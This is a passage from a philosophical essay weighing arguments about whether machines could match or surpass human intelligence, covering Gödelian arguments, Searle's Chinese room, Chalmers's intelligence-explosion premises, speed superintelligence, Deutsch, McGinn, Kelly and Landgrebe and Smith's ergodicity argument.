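Penrose's 1994 book also contains a newer argument, which Chalmers found more interesting (*Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, 1995). Suppose that a formal system F captures all of my mathematical reasoning. I know that I am sound, so I can infer that F is sound, and that it remains sound if we add the assumption that I am F. Call the enlarged system F′. I can now see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But if I am F, and assume that I am, then my reasoning is that of F′, which can't prove its own Gödel sentence. So F does not capture all of my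 reasoning. I don't have to examine F's program to conclude this, so it doesn't matter how long the program is.

The argument still depends on the premise that I know I am sound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers thinks this premise is the argument's weakest point and tries to show that it leads to a contradiction. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* similarly concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. Mathematicians' mistakes also count against the premise. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points out that Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and that Percy Heawood showed it was wrong only in 1890. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that only their "unassailable" beliefs have to be sound. But Kempe's proof must have seemed fairly unassailable before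 Heawood found the error.

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable. The argument concerns all the truths of arithmetic that an ideal mathematician could ever prove. If no machine can list exactly those truths, then no machine is equivalent to the ideal mathematician. If some machine can list them, its Gödel sentence is a truth that even the ideal mathematician can't prove. Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that one can prove this either-or statement in a formal theory of truth and provability.

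Lucas thinks Gödel clearly believed the mind is superior to machines, but the theorem doesn't settle whether the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, people can't solve them either, so this alternative gives little reason to expect people to stay ahead of machines. The other alternative, even if true, is about an ideal mathematician. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) defines it as the claim that the mathematical output of the idealised human mind differs from that of any idealised finite machine.

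Every mathematician proves only a finite number of theorems before dying, and a machine could in principle print them all. Lucas objects that what matters is what a living person could go on to do. His objection is reasonable if the question is whether people are machines, but a machine could surpass every mathematician who will ever live without being equivalent to an immortal one.

The argument still has supporters. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, a 2025 essay from Against Professional Philosophy, includes it in a case against artificial general intelligence, but admits that it depends on strong assumptions about ideal mathematical insight, which a defender of machines can reject.

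### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagines himself alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese, which he doesn't know. The rules specify which characters to send back, and the people outside can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand any of the conversation. He infers that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese merely by running the program either. A program handles symbols according to their shapes, and he thinks this can't give them meaning.

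A common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer isn't decisive. Suppose someone asks the man in English whether he likes tea, and he says no. Someone else asks him the same question in Chinese, and by following the rules he writes that he loves it. He doesn't know that he has contradicted himself. It seems natural to say that two sets of opinions now share one body. If so, the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether there is understanding behind the Chinese answers. The systems reply blocks Searle's proof that there is no such understanding, though it doesn't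 prove that there is.

Other critics offer the robot reply, suggesting that the symbols in the room have no meaning because nothing connects them to the things they stand for. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, it could see tea and pour it, and its symbol for tea would have some connection with tea. Searle answers that a camera would only supply more symbols. If he sat inside the robot's head following rules, he wouldn't know that some of the symbols came from a camera. But this again relies on what the man inside knows, so it is open to the same objection. Searle makes a stronger point when he says that anyone who gives the robot reply has already conceded that running a program isn't enough by itself.

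Searle accepts that some machines can understand, since he thinks people are biological machines. He also thinks an artificial machine could understand Chinese if it had whatever powers of the brain produce understanding.

Nor does he claim that a computer would perform badly. His story starts from the assumption that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and we could just as easily assume that it answers better. Give Searle a program that is better at physics than any physicist. He could then pass out solutions to problems that had defeated everyone, without understanding any of them, and physicists would be foolish to ignore them. (They would have to be patient. At one step a second, he would need more than 30,000 years to carry out a trillion steps.)

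Searle points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated mind may likewise lack the experience of understanding. But a simulated pocket calculator does give the right answer to 17 + 25. If we care about a simulated mind's answers rather than its experience, it is like the calculator.

Searle's argument gives no reason to expect that a machine without understanding will eventually fail in ways that reveal this, because the room in his story never does. Against Professional Philosophy describes how Google's model Gemini got stuck in loops in August 2025 when it couldn't solve certain problems, and produced messages that looked like despair. The essay argues that a system aware of its own ignorance could simply have said that it was unable to solve the problem. But a simple calculator displays an error message when someone divides by zero, and nobody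 thinks it is aware of its ignorance. The essay also relies on Gemini's own explanation of what went wrong, even though it claims that Gemini has no knowledge of itself.

### Is anything physical definite enough to be a thought?

Ross argues in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) that some thinking is determinate in a way that no physical process can be. When a person adds two numbers, she is definitely adding, not doing something else that happens to give the same result. He claims that a physical process never definitely carries out one such operation rather than another. He concludes that such thinking is not a physical process and that a machine can only simulate it.

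He takes his main example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who in 1982 invented an operation called "quus". Quus gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only worked with numbers below 57, all her past answers fit both operations.

A pocket calculator has the same problem. One with an eight-digit display gives the right answer to every sum that fits, and shows an error for 99,999,999 + 1. We could say that it adds but has run out of room, or that it perfectly computes a slightly different function, which is undefined when the sum exceeds 99,999,999. The circuits fit both descriptions, and we prefer the first because we know its makers wanted it to add. A bigger display would only move the problem to larger numbers, since every physical device has some limit and eventually breaks.

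The obvious reply is that the same is true of people. Nobody can add two numbers that would take a century to read, and everybody makes mistakes. Kripke invented "quus" to raise this doubt about human beings. He asked what fact about a person makes it true that she means "plus", and he considered her thoughts, feelings and mental images as well as her behaviour. None of them seemed to settle what she ought to answer in cases she had never considered. Saying that her thoughts are immaterial doesn't help unless someone can explain how an immaterial thought would settle what she ought to answer.

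Ross replies that we can't coherently doubt that people really add or reason. If nobody does, then nobody has ever given a valid argument, including the critics who deny that people reason. He has a point, and most of us are quite sure that we mean addition when we say "plus". But something must make this true of us, perhaps how our teachers trained us, how other people correct us, or what we use addition for. If one of these does, similar facts could make it true of a machine. Ross's argument works only if he can rule out every such explanation, and he doesn't do that by showing that a calculator's circuits are not enough by themselves.

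Even if Ross is right, the calculator's answers are just as accurate. A machine that only simulates reasoning in his sense could still produce a proof of a conjecture that no mathematician had been able to prove, and people could check it line by line.

### New uses for old things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm can list all the affordances of an object in advance. "Affordances" is the psychologist James Gibson's term for what things in the surroundings allow someone to do. A screwdriver, for example, can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scratch someone's back. Nobody can write out a complete list of its uses, because they depend on what else is around and on what someone wants to do.

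In their view, an algorithm works with the objects, properties and operations that its programmer has defined, and can't get beyond what follows from these. Organisms differ because they have to keep themselves alive, which gives them goals of their own and makes some features of their surroundings matter to them. The three conclude that an algorithm can't find truly new uses for things as an organism can, and so can't have general intelligence.

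One of their examples is a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. If its program doesn't list "cracks coconuts" among the properties of engine blocks, the robot may be stuck, whereas a hungry person would soon find a way to do it.

Even if no algorithm can list every use of an engine block, an algorithm might still find a new one. People can't list all the uses either, yet they find new ones one at a time. If the robot can predict roughly what happens when a heavy object lands on a hard shell, it can work out which nearby objects would crack a coconut, even if its programmer never thought about coconuts.

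A machine has found a use for something that its programmers had not foreseen. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program varied electronic circuits at random and kept the ones that came closest to producing a regular oscillation. One of the successful circuits was a radio, which used the metal tracks on its circuit board as an aerial and picked up a signal from nearby computers. Roli and his colleagues could object that the new possibility came from the physical board, not from the program. That is true, and a program with no access to the board might never have found it. But people also need access to a screwdriver to find many uses for it.

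Their argument is therefore mostly about what people can foresee, and it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to write all of a machine's knowledge by hand. Against Professional Philosophy describes a similar difficulty, the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. A robot that moves a box into another room has to know that the walls are still the same colour, that the other furniture hasn't moved, and countless other things nobody would think to tell it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people cope with this through skill rather than by consulting rules. These are good reasons to doubt that programmers can state everything in advance, but a machine that learns doesn't need them to.

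The claim that only organisms have goals of their own is about what machines are. But a machine can look for means to a goal that someone has given it, as the program did when its designers wanted an oscillation. Engineers might also build a machine that has to maintain itself. And if a computer could simulate a person's brain closely enough, the simulation would presumably think of the same use for the engine block as the person. To rule this out, Roli and his colleagues have to deny that a computer can approximate what brains do. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody could obtain the model needed for such a simulation isn't enough.

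### Performance or understanding?

Only two of these arguments would stop a machine from performing better than people if they were sound.

| Argument | Would it rule out superior performance? | Would it rule out superior understanding? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | Yes, but perhaps only on a few questions in mathematics | Only of the same questions |
| The Chinese room (Searle) | No | Yes, if the machine merely runs a program |
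| Determinate thought (Ross) | No | Yes, for any purely physical machine |
| New uses (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman) | Yes, for any algorithm, wherever a task calls for a new use | Yes, of the same tasks |

The argument about new uses would matter far more than the argument from Gödel's theorem, because invention, engineering and ordinary housework all require people to find new uses for things. It is also the easiest to test. Every time a program finds a new use for something without being given it, the claim that algorithms can't do this becomes harder to believe. Such successes wouldn't refute Searle or Ross, who could admit that a machine had outperformed everyone at everything and still deny that it understood any of it.

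## If a machine can match us, can it exceed us?

A machine that could match any person might still be unable to surpass the best people, just as a perfect forgery is only as good as the original painting. To conclude that machines could exceed us, we need a reason to think that a mind better than the best human one is possible, and that a machine could have it.

Chalmers's extension premise is that AI (in his sense, at least as intelligent as an average human) will lead to AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human). This premise alone would be enough for a machine to surpass people. His amplification premise, which concerns how far ahead it would get, is that AI+ will lead to AI++, defined as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expects each step to take decades at most, barring disasters and deliberate prevention.

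### Can builders improve on a match?

Chalmers supports the extension premise by arguing that AI will probably come from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programmers can improve almost every program, and they could likewise improve a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution. Chalmers notes that biological reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it would not make anyone's babies geniuses.

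Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either. Once an emulation is accurate, more accuracy only makes it more like the original. This is awkward because emulation is the basis of one of the two main arguments that a machine could match people. Chalmers answers that emulations would help researchers find an extendible method, and could also be modified themselves. Bostrom suggests adding neurons to one area of an emulated cortex to see what happens, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Most changes to a working brain would probably make it worse, but researchers could go back to a saved copy and try something else.

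They would still fail if no mind could be better than a human one. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit on intelligence. The known limits on brains also have little to do with thinking. A brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts (*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*), whereas a machine can fill a building. Natural selection favors traits that lead to surviving offspring, not the ability to prove theorems. None of this proves that a mind could be better than ours, but it would be quite a coincidence if human intelligence were the upper limit.

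### Good's chain of machines

Good expected each ultraintelligent machine to design a better one. In a passage quoted in *Technological Singularity*, he predicted that such a machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Chalmers makes the argument more precise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator. Suppose that AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some proportion, and that every increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Then AI₁ can create an AI₂ that exceeds it by the same proportion, AI₂ can create AI₃, and so on. Chalmers calls the assumption about design ability a proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial in the argument.

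Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its creator. The forty-ninth machine would then be more than a hundred times as intelligent as people, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … stays below 1.22, so no machine in the series would be more than about a fifth more intelligent than people. Machines would surpass people in both cases, but by a wide margin only in the first.

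Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that a modest difference in ability between Turing and an average person made a large difference to what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of ability, because Turing also had capable colleagues and drew on a great deal of other people's mathematics. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, as telling him that each further level in an AI's hierarchy takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky recasts Good's argument as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence, and calls it an open problem.

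The percentages also depend on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to scales that fit our ordinary judgements well enough, but those judgements give little guidance about what "10% more intelligent" means.

A machine could surpass people without an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks the hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and a claim that the growth will cause a discontinuity in human history. Engineers could improve machines slowly for a century, with neither acceleration nor discontinuity, and still end up with one that did better than any person.

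### Faster, more numerous or better

A machine could surpass people by being faster, by working as a collective or by being better in quality. Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the work they can do.

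A machine's speed advantage is the easiest to quantify. Bostrom says neurons operate at a peak of about 200 cycles a second and a modern microprocessor at about 2 billion, which is ten million times as fast. Because neurons are this slow, a brain can't do much more than a hundred operations in sequence in under a second, and has to do many at once instead. Nerve fibres also carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while processors can communicate by light at 300 million metres a second.

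But parts that switch ten million times as fast as neurons don't necessarily make a computer think ten million times as fast as a person, because it may take many transistor operations to do the work of one neuron. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers a thousand operations for each neural event, with transistors that switch billions of times a second and neurons that fire a hundred times a second. Even at one billion switches a second, the computer would still be 10,000 times as fast.

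*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates a much smaller advantage for large language models on older chips. Such a model might need about 200 matrix multiplications, one after another, to produce a token. If each takes at least 100 microseconds, a token takes at least 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to 50 tokens, or roughly 20 words, a second. A person typing quickly manages perhaps one word a second. Good had expected something like this problem. He gave computers a possible millionfold advantage in pulse speed but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", in a passage collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

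These estimates have very different consequences for a machine that thinks just as a person does, only faster:

| Speed advantage | Comparison | Time to do ten years of a person's thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Words from a language model and from a typist | 6 months |
| 10,000 | Transistors and neurons, at a thousand operations per neural event | About 9 hours |
| 10 million | Switching speeds alone | About 32 seconds |

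Koch's machine would have to think roughly 88,000 times as fast as Einstein to arrive at general relativity within an hour. Even a machine 20 times as fast would have a considerable advantage, because in fifty years it could do a thousand years of thinking, more than any scientist has time for.

If a dog's brain ran ten million times as fast, the dog would still not understand prime numbers. Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence.

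Human thinking seems to leave plenty of room for something faster. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits a second, but that the information throughput of human behaviour is only about 10. At that rate, someone awake for sixteen hours a day would get through about two gigabytes in eighty years.

Machines could also work in large groups more easily than people can. Bostrom points out that a program can make many copies of itself, and that a billion copies could synchronise their databases every hour to share everything they had learned. Copies with the same goal would avoid many of the disagreements that slow down human organisations. This advantage depends on whether the work can be split into independent parts. The copies could search a billion documents at once, but they could do little to speed up a proof in which every line depends on the one before.

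Each additional mind may also contribute less than the last. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted scientific and technical advances on four lists, and found that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Other commenters suggested that earlier scientists may have already made the easy discoveries, or that a large scientific community may be unable to absorb what its members find. Copies that shared their memories would have an advantage if the difficulty is absorbing results, but not if the easy discoveries have run out.

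Quality superintelligence is the only one of the three forms that would go beyond what people could do with more time or more colleagues. A commenter in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* questions whether it could exist, since a person can carry out the steps of any computation by hand, though very slowly. If a quality superintelligence is a computer, a person with enough time and paper could do everything it does, so it might differ from a person only in speed.

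### Are people universal explainers?

Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that any mind could. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain can run any program, limited only by its speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

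Patel's interview also covers the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that some things may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, because another species might have hardware adapted to concepts that we lack. Deutsch replies that any such hardware could only be a computer, and that people could give a human brain an artificial device that sends the same signals. In another interview, Naval's *David Deutsch*, he says that people already have the most powerful way of creating knowledge. He thinks that supposing a more powerful one exists is an appeal to the supernatural.

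A fixed stock of Roman numerals eventually runs out of symbols for larger numbers, but the digits 0 to 9 can write every whole number. Another notation can improve on them only by being shorter or more convenient. If people can likewise form every possible explanation, then a machine could exceed them only in speed or memory.

But a brain that can run every program doesn't necessarily understand the programs it runs. Searle imagines himself in a room, carrying out a program for Chinese without understanding Chinese. A person who carried out the steps of a superior physicist's thinking by hand might remain just as ignorant of physics.

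Deutsch might answer that the person could acquire the physicist's understanding, not just follow the steps, if his brain were changed in the right way. But Deutsch also told Patel he would guess that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect. Nobody would conclude from this that apes can understand quantum mechanics. So if people would also need that kind of alteration to understand something, it seems to be beyond them as they are.

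Deutsch thinks people differ from apes because they can improve their own ideas by guessing at explanations and criticising them, without anyone altering their brains. People may be able to reach any explanation this way, but that is a conjecture about human thinking, and the universality of computers doesn't establish it. A better explainer might be a physical system with a more effective way of guessing, so it wouldn't have to be supernatural.

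Even if Deutsch is right, a machine could surpass us. Suppose a theory would take a person 10,000 years to work out and a machine one year. The theory would be within human reach in principle, but only the machine would have it. Deutsch replies that people could add the same hardware to their brains, though Patel doubts this would be easy. Until somebody does it, the machine will outperform the best humans, and Bostrom compares the machine with "the best human brains", not with improved ones.

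Deutsch also claims that AI builders lack a theory of how people create knowledge. In the essay that *Creative blocks* quotes, he argues that programmers can't specify this ability the way they specify a program's other features. According to *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he thought the field had made no progress towards AGI in its six decades, and that those who called AGI imminent were as mistaken as those who called it impossible. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin similarly say that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

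If Deutsch is right that we lack a theory of AGI, that may delay a machine that creates explanations, but it doesn't limit what the machine could do once it existed. It is also doubtful that builders need the theory, since evolution produced people without one. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III*, Deutsch says that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, so it would be safer to treat his own claim about how far an AGI could surpass us as unproven.

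### McGinn's closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees with Deutsch about what people can understand. *Human intelligence* (Boudry, 2019) explains McGinn's idea of cognitive closure, that every mind is closed to certain problems. Dogs, for example, will never understand prime numbers. McGinn thinks there is a natural explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, but that people will never understand it. If he is right, a mind built differently from ours might. A machine could then surpass us by understanding something we never could, however long we had.

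Boudry sides more with Deutsch. He reports Daniel Dennett's objection that a dog doesn't even understand the question about prime numbers, while people understand the question about consciousness and can keep refining it. He also points out that people do much of their thinking with tools. Nobody can picture the whole climate, but scientists can model it with mathematics and computers. Boudry imagines extraterrestrials who visited 40,000 years ago and reported that most of the cosmos was beyond human understanding. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has not changed since.

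This is a good reason not to declare any particular problem insoluble. It is a weaker reason to believe that people can understand everything, because our successes all involve things we turned out to be able to understand. If there are questions we can't formulate, they won't appear on anyone's list of failures. Boudry accepts that there may be such questions, but says that nothing can be said about them.

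He also distinguishes failing to find a theory from finding one but not understanding it. Physicists use quantum mechanics with great success, though many find it hard to understand. A machine might similarly give us a theory that worked perfectly but no person could understand.

McGinn doesn't think machines could leave us far behind. In *Limits of Intelligence*, he argues that there is only so much to be intelligent about. He compares reality to checkers, where you can only get so good once you know the rules. He guesses that people are about nine tenths of the way to the limit, so another species might surpass us somewhat, but not colossally.

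He is right about some things, such as noughts and crosses. Two careful players always draw, so no superintelligence could beat a careful adult. Strictly speaking, then, a machine could not do better than people in *every* area, and the claim has to leave out areas where people are already perfect.

But few areas are like noughts and crosses, and McGinn's list of areas without room for large differences includes chess. People have known the rules of chess for centuries without always knowing the best move, and chess programs now beat every human player. Arithmetic is also on his list, although by Gödel's theorem no consistent formal system proves all of arithmetic's truths. Physicists could likewise know every fundamental law and still not know how to design a drug.

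### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because there is no single scale of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is not much good at anything else people value. Kelly expects many kinds of artificial mind to exceed us in various respects, but "no one entity will do all we do better".

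Kelly therefore accepts that in each area some machine might do better than people, but denies that one machine could do better in all of them. The lack of a single scale doesn't support this denial. If one student gets higher marks than another in every subject, we can say she did better without deciding how many marks in French are worth one in chemistry. A machine could surpass people in the same way, by doing better in every area.

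Chalmers also restates Good's argument without assuming a single scale of intelligence. He needs only one ability, such as programming, that people can improve in machines and that then helps the machines make further improvements. Other abilities would have to improve along with it. This is a difficulty, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines, and a machine that became an outstanding programmer might not become wise. Chalmers replies that it might at least become better at *building* wise machines. Perhaps it would, but it would need to be able to tell which machines were wise.

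Kelly's better argument is that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose tool tends to do each job worse than a specialised one. He says that after 200 years of industrial machinery, no single machine outperforms an average person at every physical task that person does.

Trade-offs are severe when resources are fixed, as in a penknife whose twenty blades have to fit in a pocket. But the human brain makes trade-offs too, on 20 watts. A machine with far more space and power could be worse than the best specialised machine in every area and still be better than the best human. It could also contain the specialised machines, if it could choose between them and combine their work. Kelly gives a reason to expect this to be hard, but not to think it impossible, and he allows that he could be wrong.

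### Limits that apply to everyone

Kelly also criticises what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Researchers have to do experiments to find out how cells age, and being smarter would not speed up a cell's metabolism. He says that even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

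This goes slightly too far, because people often have data that they can't yet explain. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting a little more than Newton's theory allowed, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915. A better physicist might have explained it decades earlier. But Kelly is right that thinking is only part of science, and it is easy to calculate how much this matters.

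Suppose a research project takes ten years, five of thinking and five of experiments. A machine that thinks a hundred times as fast would do the thinking in 0.05 years, or about 18 days, but the experiments would still take five years. The project would take 5.05 years, which is only 1.98 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. If the machine that thinks a hundred times as fast also chose its experiments so well that it needed only half of them, it would finish in 2.55 years.

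The same calculation applies to Good's chain of machines. Chalmers considers a machine that takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The next design takes one year, the next six months, and since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, there would be infinitely many generations within four years. He adds that the laws of physics would prevent this, but an ordinary delay would be enough to stop it. Suppose manufacturing and testing take six months of the first two years and never get faster. The generations then take 2, 1.25, 0.875 years and so on, but never less than six months. After ten years there would be about 14 generations, and the last machine would be about 3.8 times as intelligent as the first designer.

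So the explosion would be much slower, but people would still fall behind, because their experiments take time too. In the first example, the machine finishes a project in just over five years that takes human researchers ten. A shared limit still allows one to surpass the other, just as some runners are faster than others although the speed of light limits them all. To show that a machine can't surpass people, a critic would need to find a limit that applies only to the machine, or one that people have already reached.

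The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation's tools and records rather than in individual brains. A brilliant person born 40,000 years ago would not have designed a computer. This is a serious objection to Good's picture of a single brilliant machine that improves itself alone. It is a weaker argument that machines can't surpass us, because a machine may be able to use the same tools and records and gain more from them, just as one person can learn more than another from the same library. The machine would be at a disadvantage only if it couldn't use some of what civilisation provides.

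Evidence also cannot settle every choice between theories. Hendrik Lorentz's theory of an undetectable ether and Einstein's special theory of relativity make the same predictions, so no measurement can decide between them, even for a superintelligence. Physicists preferred Einstein's for other reasons, including its simplicity. A superintelligence might, however, think of more rival theories than people do, and find experiments to decide between those whose predictions differ.

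Finally, some problems take too much computation. Deutsch's example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a number of cities. Many versions of it would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. With the best known methods that guarantee the shortest route in every case, the time needed roughly doubles with each extra city. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a machine a million times as fast as its rival would still do better, but it could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

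## Can anyone obtain the model, or the training, that would produce such a machine?

The arguments that a machine could match or surpass people contain no method for building one. Two groups of critics have argued, on technical grounds, that nobody will ever find one. Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that builders can't obtain a mathematical model of human intelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that builders also can't succeed by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the training would take too long.

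### A model that nobody can write down

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue roughly as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
2. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
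4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. So nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

They mean that nobody ever will, and they think even a machine with the intelligence of a crow is out of reach.

A system can have many parts without being complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. An airliner has millions, but its designers can predict how it will fly, and Landgrebe and Smith call a predictable system of this sort a logic system. In a review on Philosophie.ch, the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven features they ascribe to complex systems. They would find all seven in a human body. It gains and loses parts, as when someone eats or sheds skin. Different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and all four fundamental forces of physics act on them at once. A constant supply of energy keeps the body from settling into equilibrium. Its boundary with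 its surroundings keeps shifting, and a small difference now can make a large difference later. Lastly, its behaviour is non-ergodic, the feature on which Landgrebe and Smith rely most in their paper of October 2026.

They think conversation is complex too. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, repeats their example of how long a speaker should pause. The right length depends on the occasion, such as a memorial dinner, a cocktail party or an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and on whether the other person has just looked at a phone. It is hard to see how anyone could write an equation for the right length.

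### The average player and the typical player

A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an undisturbed bottle of water. If we follow one molecule for long enough, it spends half its time in the left half of the bottle. If we look at all the molecules at one moment, half of them are in the left half. In symbols, if X(t) is the quantity that interests us at time t, the process is ergodic when

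lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average along one history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. The process is non-ergodic if the left side has no limit, or if its limit differs from E[X], in more than a negligible share of histories.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player flips a fair coin, which multiplies her wealth by 1.5 if she wins and by 0.6 if she loses. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what she started with. In the long run she wins about half her rounds, so her wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

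The two figures soon diverge. For players who each start with £100:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth of the middle player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | About £13,150 | About £0.52 |

The average after 100 rounds is high because a few players win enormous sums. A player needs at least 56 wins to come out ahead, and only about 14% of players get that many. About 1% end up with the average or more.

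Someone who judged the gamble by its average would therefore be badly misled. But I have just calculated what will happen to the typical player, even though the gamble is non-ergodic. Over longer periods, the growth factor per round even becomes easier to predict. After 10,000 rounds, it will be between 0.94 and 0.96 for about 95% of players.

A machine could also learn all this without anyone telling it the rules. If it watched a single player for a few hundred rounds, it would see her wealth rise by 50% or fall by 40% about equally often. It could work out the rest from that, because the rule that changes her wealth stays the same even though her wealth is non-ergodic.

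A non-ergodic process can be easier to predict than an ergodic one. Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. The average over all coins is half heads, but the average for any one coin is all heads or all tails, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after tossing a coin once, we know how it will land every time after that. Tossing an ordinary fair coin is an ergodic process, and we can never do better than guess the next toss. So a process can be non-ergodic and still be possible to model.

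Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is a special case that "does not generalise to real complex systems", because such systems lack regularity, by which they mean recurrent patterns. Their case therefore depends on the lack of these patterns, for which they need separate evidence. Human life has plenty of them: people sleep at night, greet their friends and put their words in a customary order. Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that LLMs model mostly correct syntax. Recurrent patterns may not be enough to produce intelligence, but the definition of ergodicity doesn't show where they fall short.

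### Yesterday's examples and tomorrow's cases

Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning by way of two quantities, empirical risk and true risk. Suppose a program f sorts emails into spam and genuine mail. For each email xᵢ in a sample of n, let yᵢ be the correct answer, and let the loss ℓ be 0 if the program gets it right and 1 if it gets it wrong. The empirical risk is the average loss on the sample:

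R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

If the program gets 20 emails wrong out of 1,000, its empirical risk is 0.02. The true risk is the loss we should expect on an email drawn from the distribution D that produces them:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can measure the true risk, so developers estimate it from emails kept out of the training. The estimate is reliable if the sample is large and future emails come from the same distribution as past ones. But spammers notice what the program blocks and change how they write, so an empirical risk of 0.02 on past emails doesn't guarantee a similar risk next month.

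Landgrebe and Smith think that when developers try to reproduce human intelligence, the training data never match the situations in which people use the machine, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample of the past can represent. A machine could therefore do extremely well in training and in every test and still fail afterwards.

They are right that there is no guarantee, but a system can work without one, just as a car usually starts in the morning. The developers can also retrain the spam filter on this month's emails, which restores most of its accuracy until the spammers change their habits again. The filter will always be slightly out of date, but so will a person who sorts the emails by hand.

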